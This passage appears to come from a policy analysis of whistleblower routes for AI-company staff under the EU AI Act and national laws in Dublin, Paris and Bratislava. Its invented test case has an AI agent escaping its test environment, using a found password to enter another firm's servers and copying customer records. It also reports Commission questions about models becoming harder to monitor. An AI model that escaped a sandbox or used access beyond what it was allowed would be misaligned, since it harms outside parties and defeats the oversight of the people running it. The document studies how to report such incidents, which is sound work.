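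The AI Office can use a report more safely by treating it as a lead and then demanding the same documents from the company, so that its findings cite the company's copy. The regulation also lets the Office check technical claims by requiring access to a model's weights and source code, up to everything that the provider's own employees can see. The Office can make the provider switch off the logs that would record what it looks at. If the provider can't see which part of the model the Office is examining, it will find it harder to guess who made the report.

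A report can still be useful long after the events, because the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts that period, to a maximum of ten years. An engineer who wants to change jobs before reporting usually has time, unless the danger is urgent.

### Why the AI Office cannot stop a dismissal

Under Article 6(4) of the Directive, an engineer in Dublin who reports only to the AI Office has the same claim against a retaliating employer as an engineer who reports to an Irish regulator. French whistleblower law expressly lists competent EU bodies among those that may receive an external report.

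But the protection comes from national law, which national courts and authorities apply. In August 2026 the Directive began to cover reports about the AI Act. Blueprint for Free Speech was mistaken when it wrote in November 2025 that the Office's own "powers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation" would begin then.

The AI Office can demand information from model providers, test their models, require corrective measures, have a model withdrawn from the market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. None of these powers lets it suspend a dismissal or order an employer to pay wages. The Directive requires national authorities to assist reporters in dealings with other bodies, but this duty does not cover the AI Office. In France, the Défenseur des droits can certify that someone is a whistleblower, but the AI Office has no duty to do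 so.

Proof of the report is probably the most useful thing the receiving authority can give a dismissed worker, because the employer has to justify the dismissal only once the worker has shown that there was a report. If the worker reported under their own name, the confirmation of receipt is enough to show this. An anonymous reporter has to prove that they wrote the report, so they should keep a copy, the confirmation and the login details for the reporting inbox somewhere other than a work device. They will also have to explain how the employer knew or suspected that they were the source, since an employer can hardly retaliate for a report it doesn't know about.

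### Have the member states named their AI authorities?

The AI Act requires each member state to designate authorities to supervise AI systems. These authorities are not automatically recipients of whistleblower reports, because each state names those recipients under its own whistleblower laws. The four countries do this in different ways.

France's decree listing the external authorities is almost two years older than the AI Act, so it has no entry for the Act. Some bodies already on the list can deal with part of an AI case. For example, the data protection authority, the CNIL, can look into a model that reveals personal information. In March 2026 the justice ministry promised to revise the decree, which would be a good opportunity to add the authorities that supervise AI.

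In Ireland, a regulator becomes a prescribed person for AI only if the minister names it in regulations, which is a separate step from designating it under the AI Act. An adviser should check that the current regulations cover the exact subject of the report. If they don't, the worker should report to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who can send it to an AI regulator as an "other suitable person".

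Germany's federal reporting office takes any report covered by the whistleblower law unless it belongs to a specialised office such as BaFin. It can therefore receive reports about AI even if no AI authority runs its own channel.

In Slovakia, an authority that can fine companies for breaking the rules on AI systems would receive reports about those breaches because it has that power. The law does not list the authorities that receive reports.

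These differences matter a good deal for AI systems but much less for general-purpose models, because none of these authorities can enforce the duties in Articles 53 to 55, even if a government has named it as a recipient. A national authority can often best help someone with a report about a model by telling them about the EU AI Office's whistleblower tool. Latvia's central bank does this on its web page *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, which explains who may use each tool and links to both. Every whistleblowing office in the EU could publish a similar page at almost no cost.

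### Passing a report from a national body to Brussels

Some workers will still report to a national body, because they trust it more, because they speak to it first, or because they don't know that the AI Office exists. The Directive does not oblige that body to send the report on to the AI Office, so any such duty would have to come from another law.

Under Article 88 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a national market surveillance authority (one that checks products already on sale) may ask the Commission to use its powers over a general-purpose model. The request must be necessary and proportionate to help the authority with its own tasks under the Act. An authority investigating a recruitment tool could make such a request if the fault seemed to lie in the underlying model. It is less clear that it could do so when a worker's report concerns only the model, since supervising models isn't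 one of its tasks. Article 88 sets no deadline for the Commission to reply.

The 2026 amendments added a fuller procedure in Article 75, but only for systems that the AI Office supervises. A market surveillance authority with well-founded reasons to suspect a breach can ask the AI Office to look into it, through the country's single point of contact for the AI Act. The authority must name the company, describe the facts and identify the rules in question, but it doesn't have to name the source, so it can withhold the worker's identity. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and say within four months whether it will act. If it acts, it must keep the contact point informed of major developments and the outcome.

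The four months may end after the national authority's deadline for feedback, so the worker may at first hear only that the authority has sent the request.

Only market surveillance authorities can use either provision. Ireland's Commissioner, France's Défenseur, Germany's federal reporting office and Slovakia's Whistleblower Protection Office are not market surveillance authorities, so they would have to pass the report to a national AI regulator, which would have to decide that it justified a request. Under Article 75, the request would also go through the contact point. A report could pass through three national bodies before anyone at the AI Office read it, and each might lose technical detail or reveal who wrote it.

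The law does not clearly forbid the Office of the Protected Disclosures Commissioner from sending a report about a general-purpose AI model directly to the AI Office. The Commissioner's *Policy on the Use of AI tools to prepare material for correspondence* describes the office's main role as passing reports to "the most appropriate body for follow-up", which for a model is the AI Office. But Irish law requires a suitable person who receives a report to acknowledge and assess it, and an Irish statute cannot impose duties on part of the European Commission. It therefore seems doubtful that the AI Office could fully qualify as an "other suitable person". The Défenseur has an easier task because it may direct a person to a body outside the official list and does not need to send the report itself.

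In practice, a worker would do better to file directly. An adviser at a national body or a charity can help write the report, and the worker can then submit it through the tool and keep control of the inbox where replies arrive. This avoids the question of transmission and limits how many people know the worker's identity.

Closing the gap in the law would still be worthwhile, since workers who go to the wrong body often have no adviser. The simplest change would be to add a sentence to the AI Act requiring any national authority to forward a report about a general-purpose model to the AI Office, with the reporter's consent and within a fixed time. The 2026 amendments could have included this requirement, because they added the procedure for systems in the same article.

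### Staff and record so far

The AI Office's formal powers over providers of general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It has to cover every provider of these models on the EU market, including the world's largest AI companies. The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to advise on testing (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

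Insiders are useful to a small team because they can tell it which test to repeat or which email to ask for. But the team may struggle to follow up reports within three months while it is also investigating incidents. The three people who receive reports cannot judge every technical allegation themselves, and each expert they consult is one more person who knows the details.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office still prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues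 and to use its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns. These talks can fix a problem quickly, but they can look like inaction from the outside. A worker whose report led to one might be told only that the AI Office was in contact with the company.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that after the summer's incidents, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A company's employees could check most of the answers. The same issue summarises an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who complain that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves and want the EU to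 build the capacity to verify those declarations. Whistleblowers could provide some of that verification more cheaply than a new team of inspectors, but only if they trust the reporting channel.

In early December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc, and formal investigations could follow that month or in January. In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens proceedings. If it makes an initial finding of a breach and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, it can order interim measures against a provider, including keeping a model off the market. A detailed report from inside a company could supply the evidence for such an order.

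The European Commission's page on the whistleblower tool doesn't state how many reports the tool received in its first year or how many led to a request for information. The yearly statistics under the Directive come from member states, so they exclude reports made to EU bodies. Ireland's Commissioner and Slovakia's office both publish yearly counts without exposing anyone. The AI Office would have to be more careful because there are only a handful of leading AI companies, but it could safely publish the total number of reports, the share within its remit and the usual time to a first decision. Workers could then judge whether the three staff members were keeping up.

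## Testing the national arrangements on one AI disclosure

The following case is invented. In the EU, a company sells a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk and employs an engineer on a local contract. On 14 January 2027, during a security test, an AI agent running on the model gets out of its test environment, finds a working password and enters the servers of an outside logistics firm, where it copies a folder of customer records. Six people investigate. They repair the test environment within a day, and their manager decides to tell neither the logistics firm nor the AI Office. The engineer objects by email and gets no reply. On Monday 1 February the engineer reports the incident to an outside authority, and on 22 February the company dismisses the engineer for mishandling confidential files.

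OpenAI gave a similar reason for real dismissals in the autumn of 2026. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, says the company accused three safety researchers of mishandling sensitive information, which they deny. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for an independent evaluator investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Another, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Koch, who founded AIWI, wrote the article with two others to argue against self-regulation, so he is not a neutral source. But if Balesni's account is right, a company may suspect people just because their work involves contact with outsiders.

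The hypothetical engineer has a fairly good legal position. The model is on the market, so its provider must report serious incidents, and the engineer needs only reasonable grounds to believe that this incident was serious. The copied records also make data protection law relevant, which is useful in all three countries.

### What AI company staff say they need

In 2025 AIWI surveyed staff at the leading AI companies about raising concerns. Koch gave early results in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. About half the respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge a risk, and none was confident that a government would understand a report or act on it. More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and 55% did not know about a whistleblowing policy their company claims to have.

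When the AI Office's tool opened, AIWI reported that one respondent wanted a dedicated channel where people could "feel certain that sharing information through it is both authorized and appropriate". AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes another respondent, who expected official reporting to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these figures. AIWI sent survey links through its own network and later added a public call. The survey was still running when Koch spoke, and he did not give the number of respondents. People who answer a survey about whistleblowing probably worry about it more than their colleagues do. AIWI also offers the kind of support that respondents said they lacked. A newer survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, filters out impostors by asking questions that only an insider could answer. It is open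 to employees of six companies, not including the French developer Mistral, so it may provide little information about staff in Paris.

Evidence from other industries points to similar worries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that employers had retaliated in 57–67% of its cases. In at least 40%, doubt that anyone would act on the report was a deterrent. The cases came from lists of famous whistleblowers, mostly American, so the percentages don't apply to whistleblowers in general.

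Some AI staff avoid authorities. AIWI identified 16 cases in which insiders took AI safety concerns to journalists anonymously, with examples from March 2025 to February 2026. The AI Office's tool was open for only the last three months of that period, so the count is weak evidence about how well the tool works.

The worries in the survey and the powers an authority would need suggest five tests for a reporting route. The choice of tests is a judgement, and others might weigh them differently.

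- **Technical competence:** can someone at the receiving body read the agent's logs and tell how it got out?
- **Speed:** how soon does that person have the report?
- **Confidentiality:** can the engineer stay unidentified in a team of six?
- **Power over the provider:** can the body make the company hand over evidence and change its practice?
- **Protection of the job:** can anyone stop the dismissal, or keep the engineer's salary going while a court considers it?

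### Dublin

The engineer can get confidential advice from a solicitor at Transparency International Ireland's legal centre, who will know the Irish deadlines but probably not how a test environment works. AIWI's Third Opinion service could help with the technical side. The engineer asks a question anonymously, without confidential details, and helps choose the independent experts who answer it. The experts could say whether such an escape sounds serious, a judgement that half of AIWI's respondents doubted they could make.

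The customer records can go straight to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. It is less clear who should receive the rest, because Ireland had not yet named a prescribed person for AI when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide in 2025. If the current regulations still don't name one, the report goes to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who has until 15 February to find a recipient.

The Protected Disclosures Commissioner has difficulty finding a recipient for reports about private companies when no regulator covers the subject, particularly if the worker fears penalisation. He often sends such reports to the Workplace Relations Commission, the Health and Safety Authority or the government department responsible for policy in the field. None of these is an obvious choice to assess an AI agent's logs. A recipient could object on 22 February, and the Commissioner would then have until 8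 March to decide.

The recipient would still have to involve the AI Office. Even if it forwarded the report the same day and the AI Office applied its usual limit of 14 working days, the decision on competence would come by 5 March at best, or around the end of March after an objection.

An engineer who sends everything to the Data Protection Commission could lose more time. A prescribed person can pass a report to another prescribed person or to the Commissioner, but not directly to an "other suitable person". The AI part would go to the Commissioner, and his 14 days would start then.

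The Irish route has one advantage over reporting to the AI Office. An Irish body that makes the initial assessment and then refers the matter elsewhere is still legally required to give the engineer feedback on request, whereas the AI Office has only promised to answer.

Nobody in Dublin can stop the dismissal in advance. The engineer has until 15 March to ask the Circuit Court for interim relief. The email to the manager would be valuable evidence because it shows that the company knew about the concern, which an anonymous external report can't show. It may also count as a protected report to the employer. The company might argue that raising such problems was the engineer's job. Irish law doesn't protect reports of wrongdoing that a worker is employed to detect, unless the employer is itself at fault, as it is here.

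*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, of which 44–57% is equity. Ireland caps compensation at a number of weeks' pay. Compensation that left out shares could cover only about half of what such an engineer had lost, so the solicitor should claim them expressly.

### Paris

The Défenseur des droits can tell the engineer where to report without first finding a French body willing to take the case. The part of the disclosure about customer records should go to the data protection authority, the CNIL, and the rest to the AI Office. If the engineer files with the AI Office on 1 February and asks the Défenseur for advice the same day, the French arrangement causes no delay.

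The engineer could also request certification on 1 February. The Défenseur can grant it without understanding the logs. Its lawyers have to decide whether the engineer acted in good faith and in the general interest, and both are fairly easy to establish when the disclosure is about a concealed break-in at another company.

The main risk is that the Défenseur usually sends its first analysis to the employer. In a team of six, that would end any anonymity, so the engineer should ask it to skip this step. After the dismissal, the engineer has much less anonymity to protect, and the opinion would be more useful in court if the Défenseur had heard the company.

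The certificate would not have stopped the company on 22 February. The engineer can ask the employment tribunal for an urgent order, with the Défenseur's support, but has no salary in the meantime.

### Bratislava

Slovakia's Whistleblower Protection Office is the only authority in the three cities that could have required the company to justify the dismissal before it happened. But the engineer would have needed protected status first, and a report about an AI model does not fit the Slovak rules well.

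Only a prosecutor or the authority that handles the offence can grant protected status in Slovakia. For a breach of Article 55 of the AI Act, that authority is the European Commission, which has no role in granting that status. An engineer who reports only the missing incident notice may therefore have nobody who can grant protection. This is inferred from the wording of Act 54/2019, which a Slovak court might interpret more generously.

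Slovakia's data protection authority could still grant the status for the part of the report about customer records, because it can impose fines far above the €30,000 threshold. A prosecutor might also grant it for a suspected computer crime, but such crimes usually require intent, and nobody told the agent to break in. The Slovak report should therefore concentrate on the records, and the full technical account should go to the AI Office.

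If the engineer obtains the status, the company receives written notice and learns the engineer's name. That would be a serious drawback for someone whom nobody suspected, but this engineer has already objected by email, so the manager would probably guess who made the report anyway. Many reporters are likely to be in this position. AIWI notes that three-quarters of the people who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, according to its 2021 report, had first tried to resolve the matter internally.

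Without the status, the engineer has until 9 March to ask the office to suspend the dismissal. The company would then have to prove that the dismissal had nothing to do with the report, which it could hardly do if the "mishandled" files are the ones the engineer sent to the authorities.

This early burden of proof matters because companies can usually offer another explanation for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues say that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation.

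The office's fines would matter less, because the Slovak maximum of €100,000 is about 0.002% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion a year. Ganz and Koch want fines set as a proportion of revenue because AI companies often take in more than that.

### Going straight to the AI Office

An engineer in any of the three cities can file with the AI Office on 1 February and should hear by 19 February whether the Office is competent to handle the report. The three people who receive reports may not be able to read the logs themselves, and will probably need a technical colleague to tell them which model the agent ran on and how it escaped. A qualified person should therefore see the report by 19 February, although the AI Office has not promised this.

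The EU AI Office is the only body in the case with full power over the provider's safety practices. But *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the Office can't see many of the judgements behind a company's safety claims, because providers do not have to disclose them as decisions. It proposes a public list of the points at which companies make such judgements.

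In the invented case, the key judgement is the manager's decision that the break-in did not need reporting. The company's technical records might describe the escape in full without mentioning that decision, but the engineer's email would reveal it.

Using the information without exposing the engineer is difficult. If the AI Office demands the logs for 14 January, the company will know that one of six people has talked. The AI Office could instead ask several providers for every case since the previous summer in which an agent left its test environment. It has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, so a broader version of that question would not look strange.

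But the company might leave the January incident out of its answer. The AI Office would then have to leave the false answer unchallenged or reveal that it knew more. Warning the logistics firm could help, because the firm could find traces in its own logs and complain under its own name. A complaint from the firm would be believable, since, according to Koch, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

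The engineer can make this easier by leaving out details that only one person knew and citing documents that all six could open. These steps don't help much against a manager who already suspects the engineer because of the email. The engineer would have to rely on the national remedies for the dismissal.

### If the danger is lawful

Suppose instead that the model is unreleased and the company uses it only for research. The agent enters the logistics firm's servers but doesn't copy or break anything. The company says the research exemption applies, and on 19 February the AI Office replies that the matter is outside its remit.

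The engineer in Paris is in the best position. Under French law, a threat to the public interest is enough, and the Défenseur could certify the engineer as a whistleblower even though the company had broken no rule. But French law recognises EU bodies as recipients for breaches within the Directive's scope, so a report made only to the AI Office might not qualify for protection if the danger involved no breach. Sending the report to the Défenseur as well, on the same day, would reduce that risk.

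In Dublin, much would depend on the logistics firm's business. If it delivers medicines to hospitals, the engineer can argue that the agent endangered people's health. If it delivers furniture, that argument would fail, and the engineer would have to show a reasonable belief that the AI Act applied. The continuing dispute about escaped research models would help show that the belief was reasonable.

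In Bratislava the engineer could only ask the office to suspend the dismissal, and couldn't count on it accepting the incident as "anti-social activity".

Ganz and Koch want the law to protect reports of dangers to public health and safety, whether or not the danger involves breaking a rule. French law already does roughly this. They add that an agency with the power to act is just as important as protection, and in this case no authority clearly has that power. The Défenseur could help save the engineer's job, but the company could go on testing in the same way.

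### Four ways to handle the report

The table compares four options for the original case, in which the provider probably broke the Act. The ratings are inferred from each body's powers and deadlines because there is no record of results.

| | AI Office alone | National router | National protector with the AI Office | Sector regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical competence | Good | Poor | Good | Good on the records |
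| Speed | By 19 February | 5 March to the end of March | By 19 February | Immediate for the records, slow for the model |
| Confidentiality | Good if anonymous | Weaker, as more people read the report | Good until the engineer asks for protection | Fair |
| Power over the provider | Strong | None | Strong | Strong on the records, none under Article 55 |
| Protection of the job | Courts, afterwards | Courts, afterwards | Strong in Slovakia, advisory in France | Courts, afterwards |

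Reporting to **the AI Office alone** suits an engineer whom nobody suspects or who has already left the company. The small number of possible reporters also favours a central channel. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Koch guessed that a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to notice the most serious problems, and that perhaps dozens would ever raise one. If each of the 27 member states set up its own expert desk for general-purpose AI models, most would wait years for a report and struggle to keep good staff.

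Beri and Baker also recommend one central office for the AI industry. They want it to accept anonymous reports, employ enough people to process them and include a body that tells workers whether they have reasonable cause. They also propose paying whistleblowers a share of any fine, probably more than the 10–30% that US financial regulators pay. The AI Office offers an anonymous inbox and some advice about the process, but no reward. A reward could help an engineer who is risking a very large salary, though it would arrive years too late to cover immediate living expenses.

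A national authority that routes reports is most useful to an engineer who has never heard of the AI Office, or whose report has to be split between several regulators. For the engineer in this case, though, the Irish procedure adds two to six weeks and gives more people a chance to work out who wrote the report. The Défenseur avoids both problems by advising the engineer where to file. Ireland's Commissioner could give much the same advice by phone before receiving a formal report, which he must transmit.

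**A sector regulator** with its own channel has worked well in Irish finance, where workers know whom to contact. The closest equivalents in this case are the data protection authorities. They have experience investigating leaks, can impose large fines, and would still have a reason to act if the AI Office declined the case. But they would investigate the copied records and probably not examine whether the next agent could get out. The engineer should report to both them and the AI Office.

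**A national protector working with the AI Office** is the best option for an engineer who, like this one, is already under suspicion. In 2025, before the AI Office had its own reporting tool, Koivula and Koch expected reporting to a national authority to give the strongest protection, and that authority could then refer the case to the AI Office. That advice now looks weaker, since a direct report has the same legal protection and a national authority does not have to pass the case on. The advice still has merit for protecting the engineer's job, because only a national body can suspend a dismissal. The engineer can therefore report the incident to the AI Office and ask for protection at home.

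At present the engineer has to make that connection alone. The AI Office could make this easier, without new powers, by stating in its decision on competence that the report falls within the AI Act. The Défenseur could then rely on that decision when considering certification. Slovakia could amend its law so that the Whistleblower Protection Office grants protected status based on the same decision, which would close the gap for reports about AI models.

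Ireland would need more than an amendment, because it has no authority that can suspend a dismissal. Until it creates one, an engineer in Dublin who plans to file a disclosure in Brussels should first have a solicitor ready to apply for interim relief.

An anonymous engineer would also have to prove that the decision concerned their own report. The simplest way would be to log in to the AI Office's inbox in front of the national authority's lawyer. The lawyer could then confirm who had opened it, without revealing the engineer's identity to the company or the AI Office.
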